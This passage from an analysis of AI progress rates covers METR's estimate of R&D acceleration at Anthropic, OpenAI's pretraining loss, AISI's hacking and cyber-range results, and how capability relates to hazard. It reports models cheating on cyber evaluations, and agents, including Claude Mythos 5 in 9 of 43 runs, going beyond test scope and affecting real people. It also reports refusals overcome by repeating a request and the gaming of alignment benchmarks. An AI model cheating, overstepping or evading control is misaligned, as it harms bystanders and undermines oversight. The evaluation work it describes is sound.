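As nostalgebraist says, OpenAI's pace changed greatly in 2024 and hardly at all after that, while Anthropic's rose in late 2025. But these rates are sensitive to which model ends the last period. Anthropic's falls from 22 to 18 if the period ends with Claude Opus 5 in July instead of Fable 5 in June, and OpenAI's falls from 17 to 12 if it ends with GPT-5.6 Sol.

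The same scores also pose a problem for nostalgebraist's explanation. Anthropic's first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, came out in February 2025 and scored 7.5 points higher than the company's best model of four months earlier. Anthropic's scores then rose by only about 9 points a year until September. If reinforcement learning caused the later break, Anthropic must have started using it on a large scale well after its first reasoning model. That is possible, but only the company's internal data could confirm it. The slow period also matters for METR's estimate, because a comparison that starts right after a slow period will tend to show a speed-up. METR lists an unusually slow earlier rate among the reasons its figure could be too high.

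#### How much is due to AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, which is much less than 80% of the progress. If Anthropic's pace doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, then without AI the company would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace, so AI would be multiplying its progress by about 1.7.

This is far more than outsiders expected in the spring. Todd cited Greenblatt's estimate that AI made researchers about 1.6 times as productive, which would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast, since research also depends on compute. Greenblatt expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to Mowshowitz. Both estimates predate Anthropic's newest models, so AI may have become more useful since. METR does not think AI can yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training,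 although Anthropic's researchers reported early signs of this.

The 80% figure is the weakest part of the study because it requires knowing what would have happened without AI. METR calls the figure substantially uncertain and thinks other factors probably mattered more than AI assistance in late 2025, when the speed-up began. Nostalgebraist's explanation could therefore still hold for the first months, even if AI assistance has become more important since.

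Readers cannot check most of the reasoning behind the estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. The redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR also notes that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. One METR team member declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work. The estimate may still be right, but the public case for it rests on an index in which many of the benchmarks are close to saturation.

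### OpenAI's pretraining loss

Pretraining loss can be used to track progress without benchmarks. Researchers compute it by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability a model gave to each actual next token in a text, then averaging the results (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A token the model considered 50% likely adds 0.69 to the total, and one it considered 25% likely adds 1.39. The average, also called log-perplexity, measures how well a model predicts text, not how well it performs tasks, but Raschka finds that it still tracks the usefulness of models surprisingly well.

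In November 2026, OpenAI published a record of its own models' progress in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on a fixed sample of OpenAI's code that the company had kept out of training. Pachocki wanted to give companies a shared basis for pacing development, and accepted that the figures would also help competitors.

Two days later, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a METR analysis, fitted two connected lines to these data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. This means the typical probability that the models gave to the correct token rose by about 2% a year before the change and by about 17% a year after it. Scaling laws suggest that the decline in loss should slow instead, because each further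 increase in compute normally reduces loss by less than the last.

The ratio of seven is less certain than the change itself. The earlier slope was so close to flat that a small error in it changes the ratio a lot. If loss had been falling by 0.04 a year instead of 0.022, the ratio would be about four. METR's estimates range from four to ten depending on how the lines are fitted, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report.

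Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the curve's shape is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI's test sample is small. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so if OpenAI did not correct for the change, the older trend would look flatter than it was, which could exaggerate the ratio. But a change made in 2024 cannot explain a break in 2026. A larger share of code in the training data might explain some of the break, since OpenAI measured loss on code.

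#### Delayed research arriving at once

gw (2026) raises the main objection in *gw's Shortform*, and thinks the break mostly reflects a backlog. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming together. Once OpenAI had solved its pretraining problems, it could apply the improvements its researchers had found in the meantime and use the larger supply of chips it had built up. gw is not certain that this is what happened, but argues that METR should have treated it as the default explanation.

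The list of models fits this account well. Mowshowitz points out that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. GPT-4.5, a much larger model from February 2025, did about as well as GPT-5.5, which came out fourteen months later. So OpenAI could already train a better predictor in early 2025, but its main models didn't benefit until 2026.

If a backlog caused the break, the fair comparison is with an average that includes the delay. METR's two slopes imply that loss fell by about 0.16 between February 2024 and November 2026, or 0.06 a year, which is a little over a third of the recent pace. That average is still well above the earlier rate of 0.022 a year, but the earlier rate comes largely from the years when OpenAI's pretraining had stalled, so it is a poor guide to normal progress.

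If the fall came from OpenAI working through a backlog, it should slow once OpenAI has caught up, whereas a speed-up driven by AI-assisted research should continue. OpenAI's record includes an unreleased model, left out of METR's fit, that has lower loss than GPT-6.2 Astra. This suggests that the fall had not ended by late November, but nine months is too short to tell the two explanations apart. Both could be true, since AI could have helped OpenAI work through its backlog.

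#### Anthropic's loss curve

Anthropic's loss curve, which Kaplan published on 4 December 2026, is a useful test because the company had no publicly known two-year delay of this kind. Techkoll reports that METR thinks Anthropic's loss has also fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less distinct than at OpenAI, partly because Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was nearly flat.

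This is roughly what one would expect if both companies sped up somewhat and OpenAI also had a backlog to clear. It makes a sevenfold acceleration across the industry very unlikely. Because the two companies used different test data, nobody can put their curves on one scale or say which has the better base models.

### Why loss and capability scores disagree

Loss describes a model before reinforcement learning, so GPT-4o and o3 could have about the same loss but very different capability scores. On Epoch's current scale, o3 scores 147.1, 18 points more than GPT-4o, which came out 11 months earlier. Non-reasoning models, improving at 6 points a year, would have needed about three years to gain as much. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Someone who tracked only OpenAI's loss in 2024 and 2025 would have thought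 progress had almost stopped.

The mismatch reversed in 2026, when loss began to fall much faster but METR finds no break in the ECI or in its own combined score, the METR Capability Index (MCI), which Kinniment and colleagues describe in their November update. If better prediction makes models more capable, one would expect at least some change in both indices.

Three METR researchers proposed an explanation on 5 December, in a research note that Techkoll summarises. Models differ both in how well they predict the next token and in how effectively they use many output tokens, for example to reason through a problem or correct a mistake. Better use of tokens can raise benchmark scores even if loss stays the same, and both the ECI and the MCI let models use many tokens. The two factors have contributed different amounts to OpenAI's models over time. Under this explanation, the gains up to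 2025 came mainly from better use of tokens, and those of 2026 came more from better prediction.

METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its full reports, and the authors present the idea only as a possibility. Others can test it, though. If it is right, the scores of models that have to answer immediately, without intermediate reasoning, should follow loss more closely and show a break in early 2026. It would also matter for forecasting, because the steady 14 points a year would be the sum of two sources of progress that happened to alternate, and a developer that improved quickly in both at the same time would exceed that rate.

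## Testing AI on dangerous tasks

The measures described so far mostly cover ordinary programming, mathematics and reasoning. Governments also want to know how good AI is at tasks that could directly hurt people, such as breaking into computer networks or working with dangerous pathogens. Much of the public evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government organisation founded in 2023. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) draws on two years of work with more than 30 frontier systems. AISI has published a doubling time for only one of the dangerous skills it tests, hacking.

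### AISI's hacking tasks

AISI estimates its trend from self-contained problems in which an AI has to find and exploit a weakness in a target system. These problems test skills such as web exploitation and reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares models on 70 of its 96 tasks. Eighteen need a technical background but little security knowledge, 25 need one to three years of security experience, 19 need three to ten years, and 8 need more than ten. No model could complete a task at the top level before April 2025. A year later, AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at tasks of that level.

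AISI estimates the growth rate using METR's time-horizon method with an 80% success rate. It timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It also stops each AI after 2.5 million tokens per task, to compare old and new models under the same limit. Under these conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, which its trends report called an upper bound. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. AISI describes the change as an acceleration, but part of the drop probably comes from a later starting date. The trends report charted models from early 2023 on, while the February estimate starts with the first reasoning models in late 2024. METR's doubling times for software also get shorter when the older models are left out.

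AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, added two newer models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which were both far above the two trends. AISI could not tell whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend, and its tasks could hardly settle the question. Only six of them take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt, and did the same on the sixth once AISI removed the token cap. That left almost no failures to measure from, the same problem METR had with its original tasks.

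The trend before Mythos does not depend much on any one model. When AISI left out each model in turn, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, which implies 28- to 58-fold growth over two years. This check cannot detect errors in the tasks, because every version of the fit uses the same six long tasks, for which AISI has few human timings.

Cheating is another possible source of error. In July 2026 AISI reported finding models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. Undetected cheating would inflate scores, and if newer models cheat more often, it would also make the measured trend steeper.

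### The effect of the token cap

The token cap has a larger effect on newer models. According to AISI, many models until recently soon got stuck because they lost track of what they had done or could not recover from a failure, so extra tokens rarely helped. Newer models keep making progress when given more tokens.

AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from mid-2026, shows that raising the token cap from 2.5 million to 50 million lengthened the time horizon of the best models from about 2 hours to about 14. It also made the trend for models released over the previous year about 60% steeper. If their horizons were doubling every 4.7 months at the lower cap, as in the February estimate, they would be doubling every 2.9 months at the higher one. The 14-hour figure is somewhat uncertain because it is longer than any task in the suite.

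The tokens an AI needs rise almost in proportion to the time a person would need for the same task. AISI found this on 78 of its own tasks and 211 of METR's. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week of work takes billions. A fixed cap on tokens therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and it hides more of what AI can do as models improve.

Which budget to use depends on the question. The lower cap shows how much more a model can do with a fixed amount of work, and AISI needs it to compare models because success rates are otherwise too high to calculate a horizon. The higher budget is the better guide to what a determined person could do, because an attacker has no reason to stop at 2.5 million tokens and AISI's runs of 100 million tokens cost roughly $85 each with Claude Opus 4.6.

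### Estimates from outside AISI

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) supports AISI's finding that the two newer models were ahead of the trend. Epoch combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index and fitted a line to models released since early 2025. The version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave to partner companies in April was about 7 months ahead of the line (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). The check is only partly independent because the index includes AISI's results.

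Most of those benchmarks measure how well an AI exploits vulnerabilities, and the evidence for a jump in finding them is weaker. Companies with access to Mythos Preview reported many more vulnerabilities than before, but they were also spending much more on looking for them. In curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability and raised four false alarms.

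Lyptus Research, an AI safety research organisation, estimated the growth rate separately, using 291 tasks and human completion times that ten security professionals helped to calibrate. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 452*, quotes a doubling time of 9.8 months for models released since 2019 and 5.7 months for those released since 2024. The two newest models, GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, had 50% horizons of just over three hours, above both trend lines.

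| Estimate | Models released since | Success rate | Doubling time | Growth over 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | Early 2023 | 50% and 80% | 8 months | 8 times |
| AISI, February 2026 | Late 2024 | 80% | 4.7 months | 34 times |
| Lyptus, long run | 2019 | 50% | 9.8 months | 5.5 times |
| Lyptus, recent | 2024 | 50% | 5.7 months | 19 times |
| METR's software tasks, as calculated by AISI | Late 2024 | 80% | 4.2 months | 52 times |

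The starting date probably explains much of the difference between the doubling times of 4.7 and 5.7 months. Lyptus's recent trend includes Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o, which came out before reasoning models, and AISI's does not. The success rate used should matter less, since in November AISI estimated a doubling time of 8 months at both 50% and 80% success rates.

Token budgets cannot explain the difference either, because Lyptus allowed 2 million tokens per task, close to AISI's cap. Lyptus saw the same effect with a larger budget. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that GPT-5.3 Codex's time horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when Lyptus allowed 10 million tokens.

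The tasks differ as well. Lyptus used public benchmarks, and developers may have accidentally trained on some of the solutions. Leaked solutions are unlikely to explain why Lyptus found slower growth than AISI, because newer models would probably have been trained on more of them, making growth look faster than it was.

An earlier version of the work shows how much horizons depend on the human completion times used. Peters (2025), in *ai task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, found a doubling time of about 5 months and a 50% horizon of 6 minutes for the best models of mid-2025. Lyptus's figure for early 2026 is 3.2 hours, which is 32 times as long. Eight months of growth at Lyptus's recent rate would lengthen the horizon less than threefold, so most of the increase must come from changes in method.

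Peters had given each model a single attempt per task, and tried to fix this limitation in *extending cyber task horizons* (2025). Many of the human times also came from hacking competition records, which give the fastest team's time rather than a typical one. In a discussion of the results, Peters agreed that this reliance on the fastest times could explain much of why the horizons were so much shorter than METR's. Yet the new method barely changed the doubling time, which went from about 5 months to 5.7. The growth rates are therefore more dependable than any single claim that AI can do "three hours" of hacking.

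Hacking ability has grown about as fast as software ability, or slightly slower. AISI's estimated doubling time for hacking is 4.7 months, close to the 4.2 months it calculates for software from METR's data for the same period and success rate. METR's own software estimate, for models since 2024 at 50% success, was shorter, at 89 days. Similar growth rates are unsurprising because exploiting software takes programming skill and METR's suite includes some cybersecurity tasks. For the same reasons, the hacking trend is a weak independent check on the software trend.

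### Attacks on simulated networks

The tasks in AISI's suite test one skill at a time, while a real attack can involve dozens of steps across many machines. So AISI also builds cyber ranges, simulated networks that an AI has to attack without human help. One, The Last Ones, imitates a company network with about 20 machines. An attack on it has 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Another, Cooling Tower, represents an industrial control system.

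*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* covers seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Performance improved with more computation without levelling off, but no model completed the scenario called The Last Ones until Mythos Preview in April 2026. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) gives the first results for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and AISI reported higher results in May.

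| Simulated network | Model | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | All models before Mythos Preview | None |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10, later 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Every completed run |

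Ten runs are too few to rank models with similar success rates. A result of 3 out of 10 is compatible with a true success rate of about 11% to 60%, and 6 out of 10 with about 31% to 83%, so the two versions of Mythos Preview may differ less than they seem to. The change over the year is much larger. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) appeared on 1 December, less than eight months after a model first completed an easier network.

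These results do not give a doubling time. On any one network, the completion rate stays at zero until models are good enough, then climbs to 100%. It shows roughly when AI became able to complete that network, but not how fast AI is improving. AISI had only two networks in May and chose not to estimate time horizons from them.

The early networks were also easier to attack than many real ones. The AI started with access to the network, so it did not have to break in. AISI had planted the weaknesses that made an attack possible. No staff were watching for intruders, no defensive software was running, and the AI faced no penalty for setting off an alert. An AI that noisily tries one thing after another could do well under these conditions but get caught quickly on a well-guarded company's network.

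Zero Energy is more realistic, with stronger security controls and no planted way in, so the models got in by routes AISI had not designed. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the tests, so the results measure what the models can do rather than what an ordinary user could get from them.

In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, a RAND study comparing AI agents with humans, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) call for testing AI against human defenders because it has outgrown simpler tests. They acknowledge that such tests would be much more complex and expensive, and that the results would depend on the defenders' skill. This would make it hard to measure a trend, since a model could score worse than its predecessor simply because it faced a better team.

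Realistic tests carry their own risks. AISI had given agents internet access in some tests because real attackers have it. In August 2026, it disclosed that some agents had used that access to act against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet access and started monitoring runs as they happen. AISI was ready to resume most testing around the beginning of October. Agents with less internet access may do worse on some tasks, so results from before and after the pause may not be fully comparable.

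### Biology and chemistry

The simplest tests in biology and chemistry are sets of questions. AISI wrote one for each subject, with more than 280 open-ended questions on topics such as experiment design and laboratory techniques. Experts, mostly with PhDs in relevant fields, scored 38% on the biology set and 48% on the chemistry set. Models overtook the biology experts in early 2024 and the chemistry experts later that year. By 2025 the best model scored roughly 61% on the biology set, about 60% higher than the experts' score.

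AISI also tests whether models can help with laboratory work. In late 2024, models first wrote experimental protocols (step-by-step instructions) that assessors judged accurate, and such protocols have since proved feasible in the laboratory. The best models are up to 90% better than human experts at working out how to fix an experiment that has gone wrong.

Models did less well at a longer task, designing plasmids, which are circular pieces of DNA that biologists use in genetic engineering. They could find the sequences they needed in online databases but had trouble putting a whole design together. All these results are for models released by October 2025, and newer ones are probably better. In October 2026, AISI published a test of whether coding agents can rebuild published biological AI tools from limited information.

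High scores on these tests do not show that an untrained person could use the model's help successfully, because someone who has never handled a pipette may fail even with a correct protocol. Uplift studies test this by comparing people who have AI help with people who don't. If the participants are novices, the difference between the groups shows how far AI can replace training. AISI has studied how using AI affects people's success at laboratory tasks, but in December 2025 it still planned to release more of the results.

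None of this has produced a doubling time. AISI's trends report says performance "in some areas" doubles every eight months, but that figure comes from its hacking tasks, not from biology. A model that scores 61% cannot double its score, and near the top of the scale even a large improvement in ability could barely change the score. AISI's tests of self-replication, in which an AI tries to copy itself to other computers, have the same limitation. Success rates on those tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

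Time horizons would avoid the ceiling, but they don't suit laboratory work well, since an experiment may take three days only because cells need three days to grow. Uplift studies measure something closer to real use, but each one requires recruiting and supervising people, so there will probably be too few to fit a curve across a series of models.

Regulators can use these tests to identify the date on which AI passed a certain level. Models overtook experts on AISI's biology questions in early 2024. If a government had counted that as evidence of a risk, the governance lag would now be nearly three years, regardless of the doubling time.

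### From scores to risk

A hacking score measures a capability, and estimating the harm that might follow takes a separate model. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) attempts to build one. The team asked human experts, and language models role-playing as experts, how a given score on two cyber benchmarks would change the inputs to several models of attacks. It then combined their answers in a simulation that repeatedly draws random values, so that the results reflect the uncertainty in the inputs.

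AI made attacks more effective, let attackers work faster and helped them reach more targets, but how it helped varied by type of attack. The same rise in a benchmark score could therefore add much more risk for some types of attack than for others. Estimating risk from scores also relies on expert judgment, which nobody has yet been able to check against many real attacks.

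## Which rate tracks hazard

No single growth rate tracks the hazard from AI, because capability, behaviour, access and defences change at different speeds. Almost every trend described so far measures capability or its inputs. These trends are a good guide to hazard only where a lack of capability is what currently prevents the harm.

One of the accidents in AISI's cyber tests shows how factors other than capability affect hazard. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. This required a capable model, but also a tendency to overstep, an internet connection that AISI had deliberately provided, and the absence of the safeguards Anthropic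 puts on its general-release models. AISI has since restricted that connection, which has reduced the hazard from such tests without changing Mythos 5's capability.

In its June progress report, METR (2026) assesses what agents can do separately from whether they would attempt harmful actions. To assess behaviour, it grades each incident by how far the agent knowingly overstepped the user's boundaries and by how deceptive it was. Neither grade has a natural zero, so neither can have a doubling time.

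### A simple model

Suppose hazard H grows as capability C raised to a power e:

H = k × C^e

where k is a constant. Each time capability doubles, hazard grows by a factor of 2^e, so the doubling time of hazard is the doubling time of capability divided by e. If e is 1, hazard grows as fast as capability. If e is 2, it doubles twice as often. The table uses the two doubling times for software time horizons, 7 months and 3.6 months, and a governance lag of 24 months.

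| e | Hazard doubling time (7-month trend) | Hazard growth over 24 months | Hazard doubling time (3.6-month trend) | Hazard growth over 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14 months | 3 times | 7.2 months | 10 times |
| 1 | 7 months | 11 times | 3.6 months | 102 times |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 116 times | 1.8 months | about 10,000 times |

On the faster trend, raising e from 0.5 to 2 increases growth from 10 times to about 10,000 times, a far bigger change than switching between the two trends makes in any row. Anyone who uses METR's chart to argue that a law is urgent therefore relies on a value of e at least as much as on the chart, usually without mentioning e.

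No one has measured e. Researchers would need estimates of hazard on one scale at several dates, and would have to separate the effect of capability from changes in behaviour, access and defences. For loss of control, meaning that AI systems escape human direction, they don't even have the estimates. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) notes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game them.

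The value of e also depends on how one measures capability. Training compute has doubled every 5.2 months and time horizons now double every 3.6, so horizons double 1.44 times for each doubling of compute. If both trends held, a hazard with e = 1 for time horizons would have e = 1.44 for compute. Sometimes a measure misses the growth entirely. The Chinese developer Z.ai advertised its open-weight model GLM-5.3 for its cyber skills. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai as attributing all of the model's gains to later training on the same base model as GLM-5.2. A regulator tracking pretraining compute would have seen no change between the two models.

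If behaviour, access and defences each multiply hazard up or down, their doublings per year add to or subtract from those due to capability. With e = 1, a 3.6-month capability trend contributes 3.3 hazard doublings a year. Suppose the number of people with access doubles once a year, developers halve the rate of harmful behaviour once a year, and defenders halve the resulting damage twice a year. Hazard then doubles 1.3 times a year, or about every 9 months. If the defenders stop improving, the doubling time drops back to 3.6 months. These numbers are invented, apart from the trend itself, but the same arithmetic means hazard can grow much more slowly than capability for years and then start growing as fast, without any change in the capability trend.

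### Harms that need a threshold

Some harms require an AI to complete a long project from start to finish. Suppose the project would take an expert one working month, or 167 hours. In May 2026, METR could measure time horizons reliably only up to 16 hours. Getting from 16 hours to 167 takes about 3.4 doublings, or about 12 months if each doubling takes 3.6 months and 24 months if each takes 7. The growth rate therefore mainly determines when the harm becomes possible. Recorded damage gives little warning, because there may be almost none until then.

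That date is uncertain for reasons unrelated to the trend. An attacker who needs an 80% chance of success instead of 50% has to wait longer, because 80% horizons are about a fifth as long as 50% horizons. Closing that gap takes another 2.3 doublings, or 8 months on the fast trend and 16 on the slow one. So uncertainty about what the harm requires can shift the date almost as much as an error in the growth rate.

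An AI's success rate also rises gradually around a threshold. On METR's curve, with the slope of about 0.6 implied by the gap between 50% and 80% horizons, an AI with a 16-hour horizon would already succeed at 12% of month-long tasks. The rise becomes steep when an attack needs several such tasks in a row. The last column below assumes five tasks with independent outcomes.

| 50% time horizon | Success on one month-long task | Success on five in a row |
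|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 12% | 0.002% |
| 167 hours | 50% | 3% |
| 1,740 hours | 88% | 54% |

Each row's horizon is a little over ten times that of the row above. From the first row to the second, success on a single task grows about fourfold, an e of 0.6, while success on five tasks grows about 1,500-fold, an e of 3.1. From the second row to the third, success on five tasks grows only 17-fold, an e of 1.2. The same capability trend therefore produces very different exponents depending on how many hard steps the harm involves and how far along the curve AI already is. Even a careful measurement of e for one kind of attack would not carry over to another or stay valid for long.

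In practice, the steps are not independent, and people can help with them. Someone who can do the hardest of the five tasks without AI needs AI to succeed at only the other four, which raises the odds at a 16-hour horizon more than eightfold. Skilled attackers therefore reach the threshold earlier than novices, and their odds of success rise more gradually.

### Which growth rate fits which harm

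| Hazard | What mainly holds it back | Growth to watch |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Limits on the capability of the strongest models, and their behaviour | Frontier capability, including unreleased models |
| Attacks by a few groups with early access | Limits on the capability of the strongest models | Frontier capability on the relevant tasks |
| Misuse by many people | The price and safeguards of any model that is good enough | Catch-up progress, price of use, open-weight lag |
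| Attacks on flaws with a published fix | How quickly users receive the fix | Time and money needed to build an exploit |
| Disruption from widespread adoption | How quickly organisations change | Adoption |

Loss-of-control risk tracks frontier capability because developers use their own strongest models first, often with access to the code and computers that produce the next ones. The price the public pays for a model is irrelevant at that stage. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which argues that the risk is low, considers catastrophic harm less likely to come from customers' use of the company's models than from its own internal use. Public benchmark trends will tend to give late warning of this hazard, since they mostly cover models already released.

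Widespread misuse requires only a model that is good enough for the purpose. Once frontier models reach that level, a fall in the cost of matching them adds more to the hazard than further gains at the frontier. The rapid catch-up estimates, which were the wrong input for effective compute, are therefore the right ones to use for this hazard.

### The price of use

The price users pay to run a model at a fixed level of performance has also fallen 5- to 10-fold a year on science and mathematics benchmarks. At that rate, the number of attempts a fixed budget can buy doubles every 3.6 to 5.2 months, about as fast as frontier time horizons are growing. The number of attempts would keep growing for a while even if frontier models stopped improving.

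AISI directly compared the price of hacking tasks between pairs of models with similar cyber skills, using tasks that both models solved on every attempt. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, and GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released four months later, cost $6.12. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, and DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28. With $1,000, an attacker could pay for 80 tasks with Opus 4.5 and more than 3,500 with V4-Pro.

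The 45-fold difference in the second pair compares two companies' price lists, so it is not an annual rate. The tasks that both models always solve are also presumably the easier ones. On AISI's simulated company network, which takes sustained planning, V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that was not at the frontier. Cheap attempts therefore increase the hazard from simple attacks first.

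The effect of cheaper attempts also depends on whether money was the obstacle. A lower price may greatly help a criminal who couldn't afford break-ins before, but it does little for one who can already afford more break-ins than they can profit from.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Price matters less if the developer can refuse to serve an attacker, which it cannot do with an open-weight model. AISI explains that monitoring, filtering and banning users all require control over access, and that people who have the weights can often easily undo training to refuse harmful requests. Unlike the other factors, access to a released model rarely falls, because copies stay in circulation and the developer cannot withdraw them, even if the model turns out to be dangerous.

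Current safeguards on these models are weak even before anyone removes them. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, but repeating the request a few times overcame the refusals. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a finding by the non-profit SaferAI that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks it was given. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed help with developing exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of US models. However, the model appeared harder to hijack or jailbreak than other Chinese open-weight models.

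The remaining protection is usually expressed as a lag, the number of months since closed models first performed as well as the best open-weight model.

| Estimate | Skill | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Cyber | 6 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
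| CAISI, GLM-5.2 | Cyber | about 4 months |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2 | General | about 6 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

The CAISI rows are based on release dates. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed similarly to Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) on cyber tasks and to GPT-5.2 (December 2025) overall. The most recent cyber figure, from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, is for GLM-5.3. On general capability, Epoch AI measured a gap of about 7 points on its capabilities index in October 2025 and an average gap of 8 points for the months from January 2026.

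These figures show no clear trend. AISI saw the cyber gap narrow between 2025 and mid-2026, but Epoch's later estimate is at the upper end of AISI's range. Epoch's figures also suggest that open-weight models are further behind in hacking than in general, while CAISI's suggest the opposite. Differences in tests and models could easily account for a month or two of variation between the estimates. For now, it is reasonable to assume a roughly constant lag.

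If the lag is constant at ℓ months, then

C_open(t) = C_frontier(t − ℓ)

The open-weight curve is the frontier curve moved to the right, so it has the same doubling time, and the lag delays the hazard without slowing its growth. If cyber time horizons double every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, open-weight models that lag by 6 to 7 months have horizons 36–41% as long as the frontier's, however far both advance. Open-weight models would be able to do the month-long project after 18 to 19 months on the fast trend, compared with 12 for frontier models, and after 30 to 31 months on the slow trend, compared with 24. Doubling the lag would add a one-time delay of about six more months.

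A changing lag does alter the growth rate. The midpoint of AISI's range for the lag fell from 8 months to 5.5 in roughly a year. If that drop was real, open-weight models made 14.5 months' worth of frontier progress in 12 months, about a fifth faster than the frontier itself. The lag will grow if open-weight developers can't match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 for some time, since the cyber skills of those two models were far above the earlier trend. AISI measured the gap against models from before that jump, and it warns that its result does not predict whether open-weight developers can match it.

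AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders, who can use the strongest closed models to find and fix weaknesses before similar abilities become available without safeguards. This works best if defenders get access to the frontier model well before attackers do. The lag also has to be long enough for the work. If each generation of frontier models finds more flaws than the one before, defenders will have more to repair in the same six or seven months.

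CAISI considers GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed US models, so defenders still have an advantage. But some attacks don't require a model close to the strongest. Epoch AI reported on 29 October that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working one-click exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were already public but had not yet reached users. A published fix shows an attacker where the flaw is. This does little harm if the update reaches users before an attacker can build an exploit, but once building the exploit takes less time than delivering the update, every published fix exposes users until the update arrives. For this hazard, the browser maker's release schedule matters as much as the cyber skills of the newest AI.

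Running a model on one's own hardware removes another check, because no cloud provider can see what the user is doing. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match frontier performance within a year. Misuse that requires private hardware therefore lags further behind the frontier than misuse through a rented server, though the growth rate would again be the same.

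### What recorded harm can show

If hazard is rising, recorded harm should eventually rise too, and the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US) expect it to. In June 2026, they warned that AI was increasing the speed, scale and sophistication of cyber threats (Uren, 2026). Uren explains that they are concerned AI lowers barriers for attackers and shortens the time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation. Estimating a growth rate from this would require incident counts that are comparable from year to year.

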